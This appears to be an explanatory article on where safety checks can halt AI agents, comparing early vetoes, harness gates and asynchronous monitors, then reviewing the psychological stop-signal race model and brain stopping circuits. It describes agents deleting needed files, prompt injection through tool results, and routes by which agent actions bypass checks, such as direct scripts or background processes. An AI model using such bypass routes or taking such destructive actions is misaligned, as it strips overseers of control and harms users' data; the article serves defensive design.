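# Early vetoes and late-stage inhibition in AI safety checks

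## Where an AI agent can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an email account. An agent's mistakes can change files, accounts and machines, so developers add safety checks that can stop it. A check may be a short script, a second AI model or a person with an "approve" button. It can stop the agent before the agent starts a task, while it is reasoning, or when it tries to act. Developers have to decide which of these moments is right for which kinds of harm.

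The later a check happens, the more evidence is available and the less harm it can prevent. Before the task begins, the agent has done no damage, but the only evidence is a sentence or two of instructions. Once the agent has, for example, deleted files that someone needed, the evidence is complete, but it is too late to prevent the loss.

### The model and the harness

A model on its own produces only text. To act, it needs a harness, the ordinary software that passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is the agent's request to run a tool, written in a fixed format that names the tool and its settings. Anthropic describes Claude Code, its coding agent, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

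Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the instructions, the list of tools and the user's message, and sends them to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and a single user request can involve hundreds of rounds. The harness, which is separate from the model, therefore always sits between the model's choice of an action and the action itself, and most checks on actions happen there.

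### One task, from request to repair

Suppose a company tells an agent, "Our storage bill is too high. Tidy up the cloud storage and get rid of what we don't need." The storage holds 60,000 files. One folder, exports-old, contains the only copies of last year's signed contracts, because somebody moved them there during a migration and never renamed the folder. A text file at the top level, three years out of date, describes exports-old as temporary and safe to delete.

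An early veto blocks a request before the agent starts work on it, so it can prevent any harm the agent might have done. A check at this stage can read the instruction, and perhaps the list of tools and the identity of the employee who typed it. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a company using Claude Code can attach its own script (a "hook") that runs when a user submits a prompt and can keep the prompt from reaching the model. An early veto here cannot take into account which files the agent will pick, because the agent has not looked at them yet. The wording of the request also reveals little about the risk. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent whose assignment sounded harmless.

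The agent now lists the folders and opens the old text file. A check between the tool and the model can read the file before the model does, then withhold the text or attach a warning to it. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a protection system for single agents and groups of agents, has a guardrail layer that intercepts tool results at this point, as well as user inputs, tool calls and the agent's responses. Checking tool results helps most against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, because the planted text is often recognizable as instructions. The stale note in the example is harder to catch because nothing in its wording shows that it is false.

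A check at this stage also cannot show how the model will respond to the note. *StepGuard* (2026), a method for training models that guard agents, distinguishes whether the context contains a source of risk from whether the agent's conduct is unsafe. If an agent reads the note, doubts it and checks the dates of the files, the context contains a risk but the agent has handled it safely.

Next the model reasons. It might write that exports-old takes up a third of the space, that the folder is described as temporary in the note, and that deleting it would cut the bill most. A check can read this text as it is generated and interrupt before any tool call follows. A probe is a small classifier that does something similar using the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to each word, instead of the text. How much of the reasoning a check can read depends on who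 runs it. In Bolin's example, the reasoning comes back to the user's machine as a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI can decrypt on its servers, so a customer's check could read only the summary. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI monitors its own staff's coding agents with a system that has access to the full conversation, including the chains of thought (the model's written reasoning).

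A stop during reasoning still prevents the deletion, but it cannot undo the effects of earlier tool calls. It is also based on an intention that the model may revise. For example, the model's next line might be "but first I should check whether anyone has opened these files recently".

The agent then issues a tool call to delete everything under exports-old. The harness has received the request but has not yet carried it out. A check at this point has the most information available before the harm occurs. In the notation of *StepGuard*, slightly simplified, a guard that runs before execution receives (u, T, H, a): the user's request u, the descriptions of the available tools T, the history H of earlier actions with their results, and the proposed action a. A guard that runs afterwards receives the whole finished sequence. The check before execution can save every file by refusing the deletion.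 But the command gives only the folder's name, so the check cannot establish that the contracts exist nowhere else unless it looks for other copies. In a similar incident described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project, and the agent issued a delete against the shared remote copies, when the user may have meant only the local ones.

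However well a check judges tool calls, it can't stop an action that bypasses it. If the agent writes a small script that contacts the storage service directly, a check in front of the official storage tool receives nothing. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists fifteen paths by which an agent's decision can reach its effect and analyzes which paths each of eight deployment designs covers. Five paths escape every design above the kernel, the innermost layer of the operating system. One of the five is a process that keeps running in the background after its tool call has returned. A check inside the kernel could in principle cover nearly all the paths, but it works from low-level events, such as a process opening a file, with no record of the tool call or session behind them. The paper's test runs included only four of the fifteen paths, so much of its account of coverage rests on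 analysis.

If the call goes through, the storage service starts deleting. At that point a check can measure real effects, such as how many files disappear per second, and can save whatever files remain. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user can cancel the running tool call by pressing Escape. The time available may be short. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code that would have run at about 466 files a second. At a steady pace, stopping it after ten seconds would have saved about nine files in ten, and stopping it after two minutes would have saved none. Other actions, such as sending an email, can't usefully be stopped partway through.

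Some tool calls take effect long after the agent makes them. For example, an agent might set a rule that makes the storage service delete files above a certain age. The call changes one setting and finishes in a moment, but the service deletes the files later, when no agent is running. A check that looks only for delete commands would miss this call. A person who notices the rule before the files are deleted can still cancel it.

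If an agent deletes a company's contracts from S3, Amazon's cloud storage service, the company's chance of recovering them depends on whether it had already turned on versioning, which keeps earlier versions of each file. AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* explains that with versioning on, an ordinary delete request only puts a marker on top of the file, and removing the marker restores it. A request that names a particular version deletes that version permanently. Without versioning, an ordinary delete request is permanent too. On a user's own machine, Anthropic's Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that the user can rewind, but this does not cover databases, deployments and other remote systems. A check that runs after a permanent loss can use evidence of the harm itself, but it can only prevent later losses.

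Stopping the deletion at the tool call, or partway through, is late-stage inhibition because the agent has already chosen or begun the action, but a check stops it before it takes full effect. Recovery from a backup is not inhibition, because it repairs an effect that no check stopped.

### Gates, monitors and two kinds of error

Checks also differ in whether the agent has to wait for them. A gate, also called a blocking or synchronous check, holds an action until the check has approved or rejected it. An asynchronous monitor runs while the agent continues working, so the agent may take further actions before the monitor can stop it.

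The same check can be an early veto or a late stop, depending on whether it finishes before the agent acts. In OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, a check on the user's input runs in parallel with the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have used its tools when the check flags a problem. A developer can switch the check to blocking mode, so that the agent does not start until the check has finished. In *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and running in parallel when speed matters more. In the storage example, a parallel check might flag the request only after the agent has begun deleting, which would make it a late stop even though it examines the request, as an early veto does.

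Human approval is a slow check. The toolkit can pause a run at a sensitive tool call, store its state and resume it when a person has answered. How well any check works also depends on what happens when it fails. When a script attached to a tool call in Claude Code crashes or times out, the call by default usually continues through the normal permission rules, and a company that wants the failure to block the call has to set that option. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI instead recommends treating a review that times out as a refusal.

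A check makes a false stop when it blocks a harmless action, such as the removal of 4,000 duplicate log files, and a missed stop when it lets a harmful one through, such as the deletion of exports-old. Engineers usually call these false positives and false negatives. Anthropic defines the false-positive rate as the share of harmless actions that the check blocks, and the false-negative rate as the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. It matters that the two rates are measured over different groups, because harmless actions are much more common. If an agent makes 300 tool calls in a task and one of them is harmful, a check with a false-stop rate of one per cent will interrupt harmless work about three times on average, whether or not it catches the harmful call.

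### Early in the task, early in the step

A check can come early in the whole task, near the request, or early in a single step, before that step has any effect. People who use "early" in different senses can misunderstand each other. For example, a gate on the delete call comes late in the task, after the agent has accepted the request, read the misleading note and made its plan. But it comes early in the step, before any file is deleted, so it is correct to call it either a last-minute measure or prevention.

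Long tasks further blur the line between early vetoes and late-stage inhibition. Suppose an agent requests a password in its twelfth tool call that would let it delete files in another department's storage, and would use that password in its two-hundredth. A gate that blocks the twelfth call stops that call at the last moment, but stops the two-hundredth well in advance.

### Timing, independence and cost

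Arguments for stopping an agent at one place rather than another depend on three questions. One is timing, or whether the stop comes before the harm. A gate acts in time on the actions that pass through it, provided it blocks them when it fails. An asynchronous monitor has to be fast enough, and how fast depends on the action.

A check is independent to the extent that its errors don't coincide with the agent's. If the agent relied on the stale note, a second model that reads the same note may rely on it too, and its review then adds little. To avoid this, *MAS-Guard* runs its checks on a separate model from the one that acts, and OpenAI suggests giving the reviewer of a sensitive action the exact proposal and only as much context as the review needs. Neither measure guarantees that the errors are unrelated, since different models can miss the same problems.

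Stopping an agent can set back people who meant no harm, in ways that depend on where the stop happens. If an early veto blocks the storage request, the company gets none of its clean-up done. A halt midway through a deletion may leave a folder half deleted, which can be harder to sort out than a full or empty one. A gate delays every action it covers, including the great majority that were never in doubt.

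Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied a related problem in people, who also have to cancel actions they have already prepared. One influential account treats the outcome as a race between a process that produces the action and one that cancels it. Researchers who use this account have had to work out when a stop comes too late, how separate the two processes are, and what people give up by staying ready to stop. They therefore have precise terms for questions that discussions of AI safety often leave vague.

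The comparison with human inhibition remains an analogy, and each part of it needs testing against how the software works. As the storage example shows, a harness can hold a tool call for an hour while somebody decides, but a hand already in motion can't be held this way. When a gate holds the action, the decision to stop doesn't have to outrun it, so the human case seems, at first sight, more useful for understanding asynchronous monitors than gates.

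## The race model of stopping an action

Psychologists use the stop-signal task to study how people cancel an action. A participant prepares to press a key and sometimes gets a late instruction not to. The race model, the standard theory of the task, gives the probability that the instruction comes too late.

### The stop-signal task

On each trial an arrow appears on a screen, and the participant presses the left or right key to match it as fast as possible. On a minority of trials a stop signal follows, such as a tone or a pair of crosses in place of the arrow, and the participant should press neither key. The stop-signal delay (SSD) is the time from the arrow to the stop signal. People can usually stop when the delay is short, but not when the signal comes just before the finger moves.

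Researchers knew this delay mattered long before they had a theory of it. Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018), in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, describe a 1948 experiment by Vince in which participants could not hold back a response when the stop signal came more than 50 milliseconds (ms) after the cue to act. In 1966 Lappin and Eriksen found that participants slowed their responses, which kept their rate of failed stops steady as the delay grew.

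Participants who slow down in case a stop signal comes make stopping look easier than it is, so experimenters try to prevent this. In *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (2019), Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues recommend putting stop signals on only a quarter of trials and telling participants not to wait for them. They also recommend adjusting the delay after each stop trial. The computer lengthens it after a success, typically by 50 ms, and shortens it after a failure, so the delay hovers around the value at which the participant fails to stop half the time.

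### A race between going and stopping

*On the ability to inhibit thought and action* (Logan and Cowan, 1984) described the outcome as a race between two processes. The arrow starts a go process, and the stop signal starts a stop process. The participant presses the key unless the stop process finishes first. People can also start the stop process without an outside signal, when they notice their own error.

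Experimenters can time the go process whenever somebody presses a key, but a successful stop produces no response to time. They have to infer the duration of the stop process, called the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), from how often people fail to stop.

In the simplest version of the model the SSRT is the same on every trial. The stop process then finishes at SSD + SSRT, counted from the arrow, and the participant acts despite the signal if the go process takes less time than that:

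P(respond) = F(SSD + SSRT)

Here P(respond) is the chance of acting despite the stop signal, and F(x) is the share of go times shorter than x.

Suppose a participant's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 ms and a standard deviation of 100 ms, and the SSRT is 220 ms. If the signal comes 200 ms after the arrow, the stop process finishes at 420 ms. That is 0.8 standard deviations below the mean go time, so about 21 per cent of go times are shorter, and on those trials the participant fails to stop. With a delay of 280 ms, the stop process finishes at 500 ms and the participant fails half the time. With a delay of 350 ms, it finishes at 570 ms and the participant fails about 76 per cent of the time.

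A low failure rate does not by itself show that somebody is good at stopping. With an initial delay of 280 ms, failures would fall from 50 to 31 per cent if the stop process were 50 ms faster, the signal came 50 ms earlier, or the go process were 50 ms slower. Lappin and Eriksen's participants slowed their go process.

The failure rate depends on the spread of go times as well as their average. If the standard deviation were 200 ms instead of 100, the signal at 200 ms would fail to prevent 34 per cent of responses instead of 21, because more of them would be very fast. The signal at 350 ms would fail to prevent 64 per cent instead of 76, because more responses would be very slow.

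The model also predicts that failed stops will be faster on average than ordinary responses, and fastest when the delay is short, because a key press occurs only if the go process finishes before the stop process. In the example, failed stops average about 363 ms at a delay of 200 ms, 420 ms at 280 ms and 459 ms at 350 ms, compared with 500 ms on trials without a stop signal. The main tests of the model rely on this prediction.

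Logan and Cowan also gave a version in which the SSRT varies from trial to trial. It takes each possible go time t, multiplies its probability by the chance that the stop process is still unfinished at t, and adds up the results:

P(respond) = ∫ f(t) [1 − G(t − SSD)] dt

Here f is the probability density of the go times and G(x) is the share of SSRTs shorter than x. Modest variation in SSRT has little effect on the failure rate. If the SSRT in the example has a standard deviation of 40 ms, the failure rate at the shortest of the three delays rises from 21 to 23 per cent.

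### Estimating a time that nobody can observe

Verbruggen and colleagues recommend estimating the SSRT with the integration method, which runs the simple formula backwards. They describe a participant who completes 200 go trials and acts on 45 per cent of stop trials. Since 45 per cent of 200 is 90, the 90th fastest go time marks when the stop process finished. Subtracting the average SSD from that time gives the SSRT. With the go times of the example above, the 90th fastest would be about 487 ms, and if the delays averaged 267 ms, the estimate would be 220 ms.

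A simpler method, still the most popular in 2019 for experiments that adjust the delay as they run, subtracts the average delay from the average go time. Its estimates are misleading when a participant has a long tail of slow responses. Even the better method needs suitable data. Verbruggen and colleagues advise at least 50 stop trials per person for comparing groups. They advise against making an estimate for anyone who fails to stop on fewer than a quarter or more than three quarters of those trials. They also rule out an estimate when a person's responses on failed stop trials are slower on average than their ordinary responses, because an independent race cannot produce that pattern.

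Much of the SSRT is the time that signals take to travel from the eye to the brain and from the brain to the hand. Many psychologists and psychiatrists have nonetheless read it as a measure of self-control and compared it between patients and healthy people. For a short while after a stop signal, responses are as frequent as they would have been without it, because the signal cannot yet affect the hand. The time at which the frequencies start to differ gives the combined visual and motor delay. In an experiment with 37 participants, this delay averaged about 192 ms for key presses, more than two thirds of the average SSRT of 266 ms, and it accounted for 40 per cent of the differences in SSRT between people.

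The same experiment showed how comparing SSRTs can mislead. The SSRT was 92 ms shorter for eye movements than for key presses, suggesting that people could stop their eyes more quickly. The researchers then mixed the stop signals with signals that participants had to ignore, and measured the time between the first effect of any signal and the first difference between the two kinds. This is roughly how long it takes to tell that a signal means stop, and it was about 71 ms longer for the eyes than for the hands.

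This finding matters little to somebody who only wants to know whether a stop will come in time, because a delay in the optic nerve lets the action through just as a delay in deciding does. But it undermines the use of the SSRT as a measure of the decision to stop. So does the SSRT's dependence on how often people try to stop, which is easy to miss because researchers express the SSRT in milliseconds. A participant who ignores one signal in ten will fail to stop more often, and the integration method will convert the extra failures into a longer SSRT.

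### Stops that never start

*Two types of response inhibition failures in humans* (2026) describes the dominant view of why people fail to stop, which is that inhibition is too slow to intercept the movement. But a person can also fail because the stop process never begins, perhaps because their attention has wandered. Researchers call this a trigger failure. If t is the chance of a trigger failure, the simple formula becomes:

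P(respond) = t + (1 − t) F(SSD + SSRT)

The go process runs alone with probability t, in which case the participant acts. Otherwise the race runs as before. A trigger-failure rate of 5 per cent has the following effect for the participant in the example.

| Delay (SSD) | Stop process finishes at | Failures, t = 0 | Failures, t = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 220 ms | 0.3% | 5.2% |
| 100 ms | 320 ms | 3.6% | 8.4% |
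| 200 ms | 420 ms | 21.2% | 25.1% |
| 280 ms | 500 ms | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| 350 ms | 570 ms | 75.8% | 77.0% |

Trigger failures add little to the failure rate at long delays, because most stops would have come too late anyway, but they cause most failures at short delays. Neither an earlier signal nor a faster stop process can bring the failure rate below 5 per cent. Halving the SSRT to 110 ms would cut failures at the 200 ms delay from 25 to about 8 per cent, and trigger failures would make up well over half of those remaining.

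Experimenters can look for this floor by presenting some stop signals at the same moment as the arrow. Verbruggen and colleagues report that participants sometimes fail to stop even then. Researchers who overlook trigger failures overestimate the SSRT. In the example, applying the integration method to the 25.1 per cent failure rate at the 200 ms delay would give an estimate of 233 ms instead of 220 ms. At a 100 ms delay, the estimate would be 262 ms.

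*A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures* (Matzke, Love and Heathcote, 2016) separates the two causes with a statistical model that estimates t along with the distribution of SSRTs. The model has changed how researchers interpret clinical results. Researchers had found longer SSRTs in people with schizophrenia and inferred that inhibition was impaired. *Failures of cognitive control or attention*, a reanalysis of two such datasets, attributes the longer estimates partly to trigger failures and partly to a stop process that starts late, and so to attention more than to inhibition itself. Healthy participants also have trigger failures, at a lower but still substantial rate.

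Such estimates have assumed particular shapes for the distributions of go times and SSRTs. At a conference in July 2026, Colonius, Diederich and Jahansa proposed a test for whether trigger failures occur and a way to estimate their rate under more general assumptions (*Modeling trigger failures in the stop signal task*).

### Two kinds of independence

The full name of the theory is the independent race model, and "independent" covers two separate assumptions.

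Context independence means that the go process runs the same way whether or not a stop signal appears. Writing T_go for the time the go process takes:

P(T_go < t | stop signal) = P(T_go < t | no stop signal), for every t

Experimenters need this assumption because they can't observe the go time when a stop succeeds. They take the distribution F from the trials without a signal and use it for the trials with one. If a sudden tone distracts people from reading the arrow, the go process is slower on stop trials, and F is wrong for them.

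Stochastic independence means that, on a given trial, the speed of one process gives no information about the speed of the other:

P(T_go < a and T_stop < b) = P(T_go < a) × P(T_stop < b), for every a and b

Drifting attention could break this assumption by slowing both processes on the same trials. Context independence could still hold, because attention may drift just as often on trials with a signal as on trials without one. In the simple version of the model, stochastic independence holds automatically because SSRT is constant and so can't vary with anything else.

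When the SSRT varies, a correlation between the stop and go times changes how often stops fail. In the earlier example, with a delay of 200 ms, an SSRT standard deviation of 40 ms and jointly normal times, 23 per cent of stops fail if the two processes are independent. The failure rate falls to 18 per cent if slow stops tend to accompany slow responses (a correlation of 0.5), and rises to 26 per cent if they tend to accompany fast responses (a correlation of −0.5). Stopping is therefore more reliable when the stop process is fastest on the same trials as the go process than when the two are independent.

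Matzke and colleagues distinguish both assumptions from functional independence, which means that anything that changes the speed of one process does not affect the other. The race model does not require functional independence, and experiments have produced conflicting results about when it holds.

### Failed stops that are too slow

The largest test of context independence is *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (2021). Bissett, Jones and colleagues analyzed 860,568 trials from 675 people, in 25 experimental conditions drawn from 14 datasets. They compared the response time on each failed stop with the response time on the trial just before it, if that trial had no stop signal. Because the two trials were consecutive, gradual slowing over the experiment could not explain a difference between them.

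They counted a violation only when failed stops were slower on average than ordinary responses. In the worked example, failed stops after a signal at 100 ms should average about 280 ms, compared with 500 ms for ordinary responses. An average of 450 ms would contradict the model badly, but this test would miss it because it is still below 500 ms.

Even so, the averages across conditions showed violations at delays under 200 ms and seldom at longer ones. The pattern appeared with both sounds and visual signals, and in both fast and slow participants. Trigger failures can't explain the violations, because when the stop process never starts, the go process runs alone, and responses made despite the stop signal should be as slow as ordinary ones but no slower. If the two processes are otherwise unrelated, something about the stop signal must have slowed the go process without cancelling it.

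Violations at short delays were statistically significant in a model that pooled all 25 conditions. Analyzed separately, only 6 of the conditions showed a significant violation at a short delay, partly because people rarely fail to stop at short delays, which leaves few trials to analyze. In one experiment designed to test for violations, with 24 people and 11 fixed delays, the violation was significant only when the arrow and the signal came at the same time. Most of the data came from the researchers' own experiments, though smaller studies by other groups had found the same pattern.

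Short delays are common in the task. In these data, 53 per cent of stop trials had delays of 200 ms or less. When Bissett and colleagues left out delays below 200 ms, the estimated SSRT became shorter in 24 of the 25 conditions. An apparent effect of stop-signal frequency also disappeared. People had seemed to stop faster when stop signals came on 40 per cent of trials instead of 20, but only participants whose delays were mostly short showed this effect.

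A later study, *Proactively Adjusting Stopping*, did find faster stopping when signals were frequent, and four separate checks found no violation of context independence. Its go task, matching arrows to arrow keys, was easier, which may explain the difference. *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task* also suggests that the difficulty of the go task matters. When its 32 participants made easy comparisons between numbers, failed stops were faster than ordinary responses, averaging 483 ms against 545 ms, as the race model predicts. For the hardest comparisons, the averages were 550 and 571 ms, with no reliable difference. This complicates an untested suggestion by Bissett and colleagues to make the go task harder so that short delays would become rare.

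Experimenters can also break context independence by accident. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, a large American project that follows children as they grow up, used a stop-signal task in which the stop signal replaced the arrow. Children therefore saw the arrow for an average of 569 ms on go trials but only 228 ms on stop trials. In *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data*, Bissett, Hagen and colleagues found that the children chose the correct key on 90 per cent of their ordinary responses but only 79 per cent of their failed stops, so the shorter view had impaired the go process. Yet the usual check, which looks for failed stops that are slower on average than ordinary responses, would have flagged only 524 of the 8,464 children, or 6.2 per cent.

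They then simulated three ways in which the short view of the arrow might have changed the children's behavior and applied the standard estimate to each. If it only slowed the go process, the estimate was 75 ms too long. If children guessed when they had barely seen the arrow, the estimate was 61 ms too short. If confusion slowed both going and stopping, it was 22 ms too long. A researcher who doesn't know which of these happened can't correct the estimate, or even tell whether it is too long or too short.

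Bissett and colleagues consider two kinds of explanation for the violations in ordinary stop-signal tasks. Short delays may be special because the arrow and the signal merge into one event or compete for the same limited attention. If so, researchers could discard those trials or model them separately. Alternatively, the stop process may be weak on some trials at every delay, so that it slows the action without cancelling it. A weak stop that begins early has more time to slow the action, so the slowing would be visible only at short delays. Discarding the short delays would then hide the problem but leave it in the remaining data. Their simulations could reproduce the pattern under either explanation, but they chose the parameters by hand, so the simulations do not show which explanation is correct.

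### Races with linked runners

*Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues, 2023) showed that stochastic dependence between the go and stop processes can produce slow failed stops even when the stop signal does not affect the go process. Slow failed stops therefore do not prove that context independence is false.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that on nine trials in ten the go process takes 480 ms and the stop process takes 200 ms. On the tenth trial attention lapses, and both take 600 ms. Lapses are equally common with and without a stop signal, so context independence holds, and the average go time is 492 ms. Now suppose the signal comes at 100 ms. On an attentive trial the stop process finishes at 300 ms and the participant stops. On a lapsed trial it finishes at 700 ms, too late to prevent a key press at 600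 ms. Every failed stop therefore takes 600 ms, far longer than the average response. If the signal comes at 300 ms, the participant fails to stop on every trial, and failed stops average 492 ms, the same as ordinary responses. The anomaly therefore appears only at the short delay, much as in the data.

Colonius and colleagues treat the general case with copulas, functions that join two probability distributions into one joint distribution. A copula lets a modeler keep the distributions of go times and SSRTs fixed while varying how closely the two are linked. Independence is the special case in which the joint probability is the product of the separate ones. Only some links produce the forbidden pattern.

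With this freedom, the data no longer determine the SSRT. Experimenters see only which process finished first and, on failed stops, the go time. They can't recover how the go and stop times vary together, so they have to choose a copula, and the estimate depends on that choice. They also can't easily tell whether a violation comes from context dependence, stochastic dependence or both. Colonius and colleagues present their models as a proof of concept and leave fitting real data to later work.

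Conversely, behavior that looks independent may come from processes that interact. Brain recordings show networks of neurons in which activity for going and activity for stopping affect each other. In *Inhibitory control in mind and brain* (2007), Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues showed that a simple network of competing units can still behave like an independent race. A good fit to the race model is therefore weak evidence that the two processes are separate in the brain.

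### What a stop mechanism needs

The SSRT is much less trusted than it was as a pure measure of how quickly a person can inhibit an action, and its exact value is doubtful wherever short delays are common. The logic of the race has held up better. People still fail to stop more often when the signal comes later, and slower actions are still easier to stop. In dependent race models, whichever process finishes first still decides the outcome, and only the relation between the two finishing times changes. Even the weak stops that Bissett and colleagues propose add a condition for success, since the stop process must be strong enough to cancel the action as well as start in time.

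A designer could try to improve each term in the formula with trigger failures. A shorter SSD means detecting earlier that a stop is needed. A smaller t means that the stop starts more reliably once the signal is there. A shorter SSRT means less delay between the signal and its effect. For a monitor on an AI agent, that delay includes the time to reach a verdict and deliver the command to halt.

Improvements in one term can't always make up for weakness in another. In the worked example, detecting the problem at a delay of 100 ms instead of 200 cuts failures from 25 to 8 per cent. Reducing the delay to zero removes only about three more percentage points, and after that only better triggering helps.

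The remaining term, F, is the speed of the go process. Slowing the go process can allow a stop to succeed even if the stop process is no faster, provided the action is delayed long enough for the stop to finish. But a participant who waits responds more slowly on every trial, including the three quarters that have no stop signal.

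## How the brain stops an action

The race model predicts whether a stop will succeed from the finishing times of two processes, but does not specify what those processes are. In the brain, they consist of activity in groups of neurons, many of them connected. These connections help explain why a stop signal first holds back movement in general and only later cancels a particular action, and why stopping one hand disturbs the other.

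### The stopping circuit

The basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, keep the body still by default. Their output neurons constantly inhibit the thalamus, which relays activity to the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. To make a movement, the brain has to lift this inhibition, which it does when neurons in the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, silence the output neurons. Anatomists call this route the direct pathway, and it carries the race model's go process.

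The brain stops an action by restoring inhibition of the thalamus. Diesburg and Wessel (2021), in *The Pause-then-Cancel model of human action-stopping*, describe the standard account of how this happens in people. When a stop signal appears, two regions at the front of the brain become active: the right inferior frontal cortex, low on the right side, and the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), near the midline at the top. Signals from the front of the brain then excite the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure in the basal ganglia, through the hyperdirect pathway, so named because it bypasses the striatum. The subthalamic nucleus excites the basal ganglia's output neurons, which inhibit the thalamus more strongly, and the motor cortex loses the input that sustained the command to move.

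Researchers disagree about which of the two frontal regions starts this chain. People with damage to the right inferior frontal cortex take longer to stop, and more extensive damage goes with a longer SSRT. But the region also responds to rare events that people only have to count or ignore, so it may detect the stop signal without triggering the stop. The pre-SMA helps link actions to the rules of a task. It responds more strongly when people have to stop than when they merely notice something conspicuous, and electrical stimulation there can halt a person's speech. Disrupting the pre-SMA with magnetic pulses slows stopping, but two of the experiments targeted points about three centimetres apart, so they may not have disrupted the same region.

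The evidence for the pathway itself is better. In 2020, Chen and colleagues stimulated the subthalamic nucleus in people and recorded activity in the right inferior frontal cortex 1 to 2 ms later, which is too soon for the signal to have passed through other regions.

### A fast pause and a slower cancellation

Based on recordings in rats, Schmidt and Berke proposed in 2017 that stopping has two stages. In the first, the pause, the hyperdirect pathway raises the amount of drive from the striatum needed to start a movement. The command to move is still active, so the action could go ahead once the pause wore off. In the second, the cancellation, neurons in the globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia, inhibit the striatum and shut off the drive for that movement. Cancelling takes longer because the signal passes through more neurons, and the pause holds the movement back in the meantime.

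The rats kept their noses in a central port until a sound signaled which side port to visit. On some trials, a burst of white noise then signaled them to stay. Neurons in the subthalamic nucleus responded as early as 15 ms after the noise, whether or not the rat managed to stop. Neurons in the substantia nigra, an output nucleus of the basal ganglia, became more active at about 35 ms, but only when the rat succeeded. When the rat failed to stop, the striatum had presumably silenced these neurons before the excitation arrived. If so, the outcome of the race depends on which of two opposing inputs reaches the same neurons first.

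Neurons in the globus pallidus responded later, after 60 to 80 ms. They responded to the stop signal but not the go signal, and the activity in the striatum driving the movement fell soon afterwards.

The pause is much less specific. Schmidt and Berke suggest that the go signal also triggers it, and that any task-relevant event may do so. A pause therefore carries little information about which action to stop, or whether to stop at all.

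Context independence does not hold in this model, because the pause slows the go process on every stop trial. A pause without a cancellation would be one form of the weak stop that Bissett and colleagues suggested, although the rat recordings do not test this.

Diesburg and Wessel argue that people stop in the same two stages as rats. The pathways are the same in both species, but the timings may differ, because the rats had trained so heavily that they probably stopped faster than a person would. In the two-stage model, the hyperdirect pathway and the slower indirect pathway, which runs through the striatum and globus pallidus, both contribute whenever someone responds to a stop signal. This contradicts the usual view among researchers who study people. They had mostly attributed stopping in response to a signal to the hyperdirect pathway, and stopping that a person has prepared for or aims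 at one action among several to the indirect pathway.

### Which brain signals come early enough

Brain activity that begins after a stop has taken effect cannot have caused it. Verbruggen and Logan, in *Response inhibition in the stop-signal paradigm*, therefore compare the timing of neural activity with the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), an estimate of how long stopping takes. In monkeys that had to cancel eye movements, some neurons in the frontal eye field, a cortical area that helps direct gaze, changed their activity before the SSRT, so they could have contributed to the stop. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex changed their activity only after the SSRT. They carried information about errors and rewards, which suggests that they help monitor performance.

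In people, researchers disagree about how early a brain signal must begin to count as a cause of stopping. Participants sometimes stop a key press after the finger muscle has started to contract, and electrodes on the skin can show when the contraction fades. Raud and Huster found in 2017 that it faded about 150 ms after the stop signal, nearly 50 ms before the estimated stop-signal reaction time (SSRT). If the stop has reached the hand by then, a brain signal must begin earlier than the SSRT suggests to have caused it.

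Some signals pass this stricter test. Short bursts of rhythmic activity over the frontal cortex, at 15 to 29 cycles a second, come about 20 ms before a general drop in muscle excitability and about 40 ms before the stop shows in the responding hand. The P3, a slow wave that researchers record from the scalp and have often read as a sign of inhibition, does less well because it begins only shortly before the SSRT, when the muscle may already have relaxed.

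The two-stage model can explain both early and late signals, since the early ones may belong to the pause and the late ones to the cancellation. A late signal could still matter after the muscle had relaxed, because without a cancellation the command would remain and the movement might resume. This explanation is plausible, but a model that allows for both kinds of signal is hard to refute by timing alone.

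The pause complicates another old argument about whether the first responses to a stop signal reflect noticing it or acting on it. According to Diesburg and Wessel, any conspicuous event automatically inhibits movement, so noticing a stop signal already begins to stop the movement. An experimenter who adds surprising signals that require no stop, to isolate attention, will also trigger the pause.

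### Whether the stop begins at all

In *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway*, Sebastian, Forstmann and Matzke (2025) used brain scans of 113 healthy adults to look for the basis of trigger failures, in which a person fails to start the stop process. They estimated that these failures occurred on 10.5 per cent of stop trials on average, with individual rates from 2.5 to 45 per cent.

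People with more trigger failures had less activity around the subthalamic nucleus when they stopped successfully (a correlation of −0.28) and less in the substantia nigra when they failed to stop (−0.31). The SSRT had little relation to activity in either region. Sebastian and colleagues conclude that the hyperdirect pathway matters more for how reliably a stop begins than for how long it takes.

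The substantia nigra result is partly to be expected, because a person with many trigger failures has many failed stops on which the circuit never started, and these lower the average. The result for successful stops is more informative, because a trigger failure seldom ends in a successful stop. Still, each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the differences between people, and each person had only 32 stop trials, fewer than the 50 that Verbruggen and colleagues advise for comparing groups. Studies with more powerful scanners have also found the subthalamic nucleus more active on failed stops than on successful ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its activity makes stopping succeed.

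### Connected neurons that look independent

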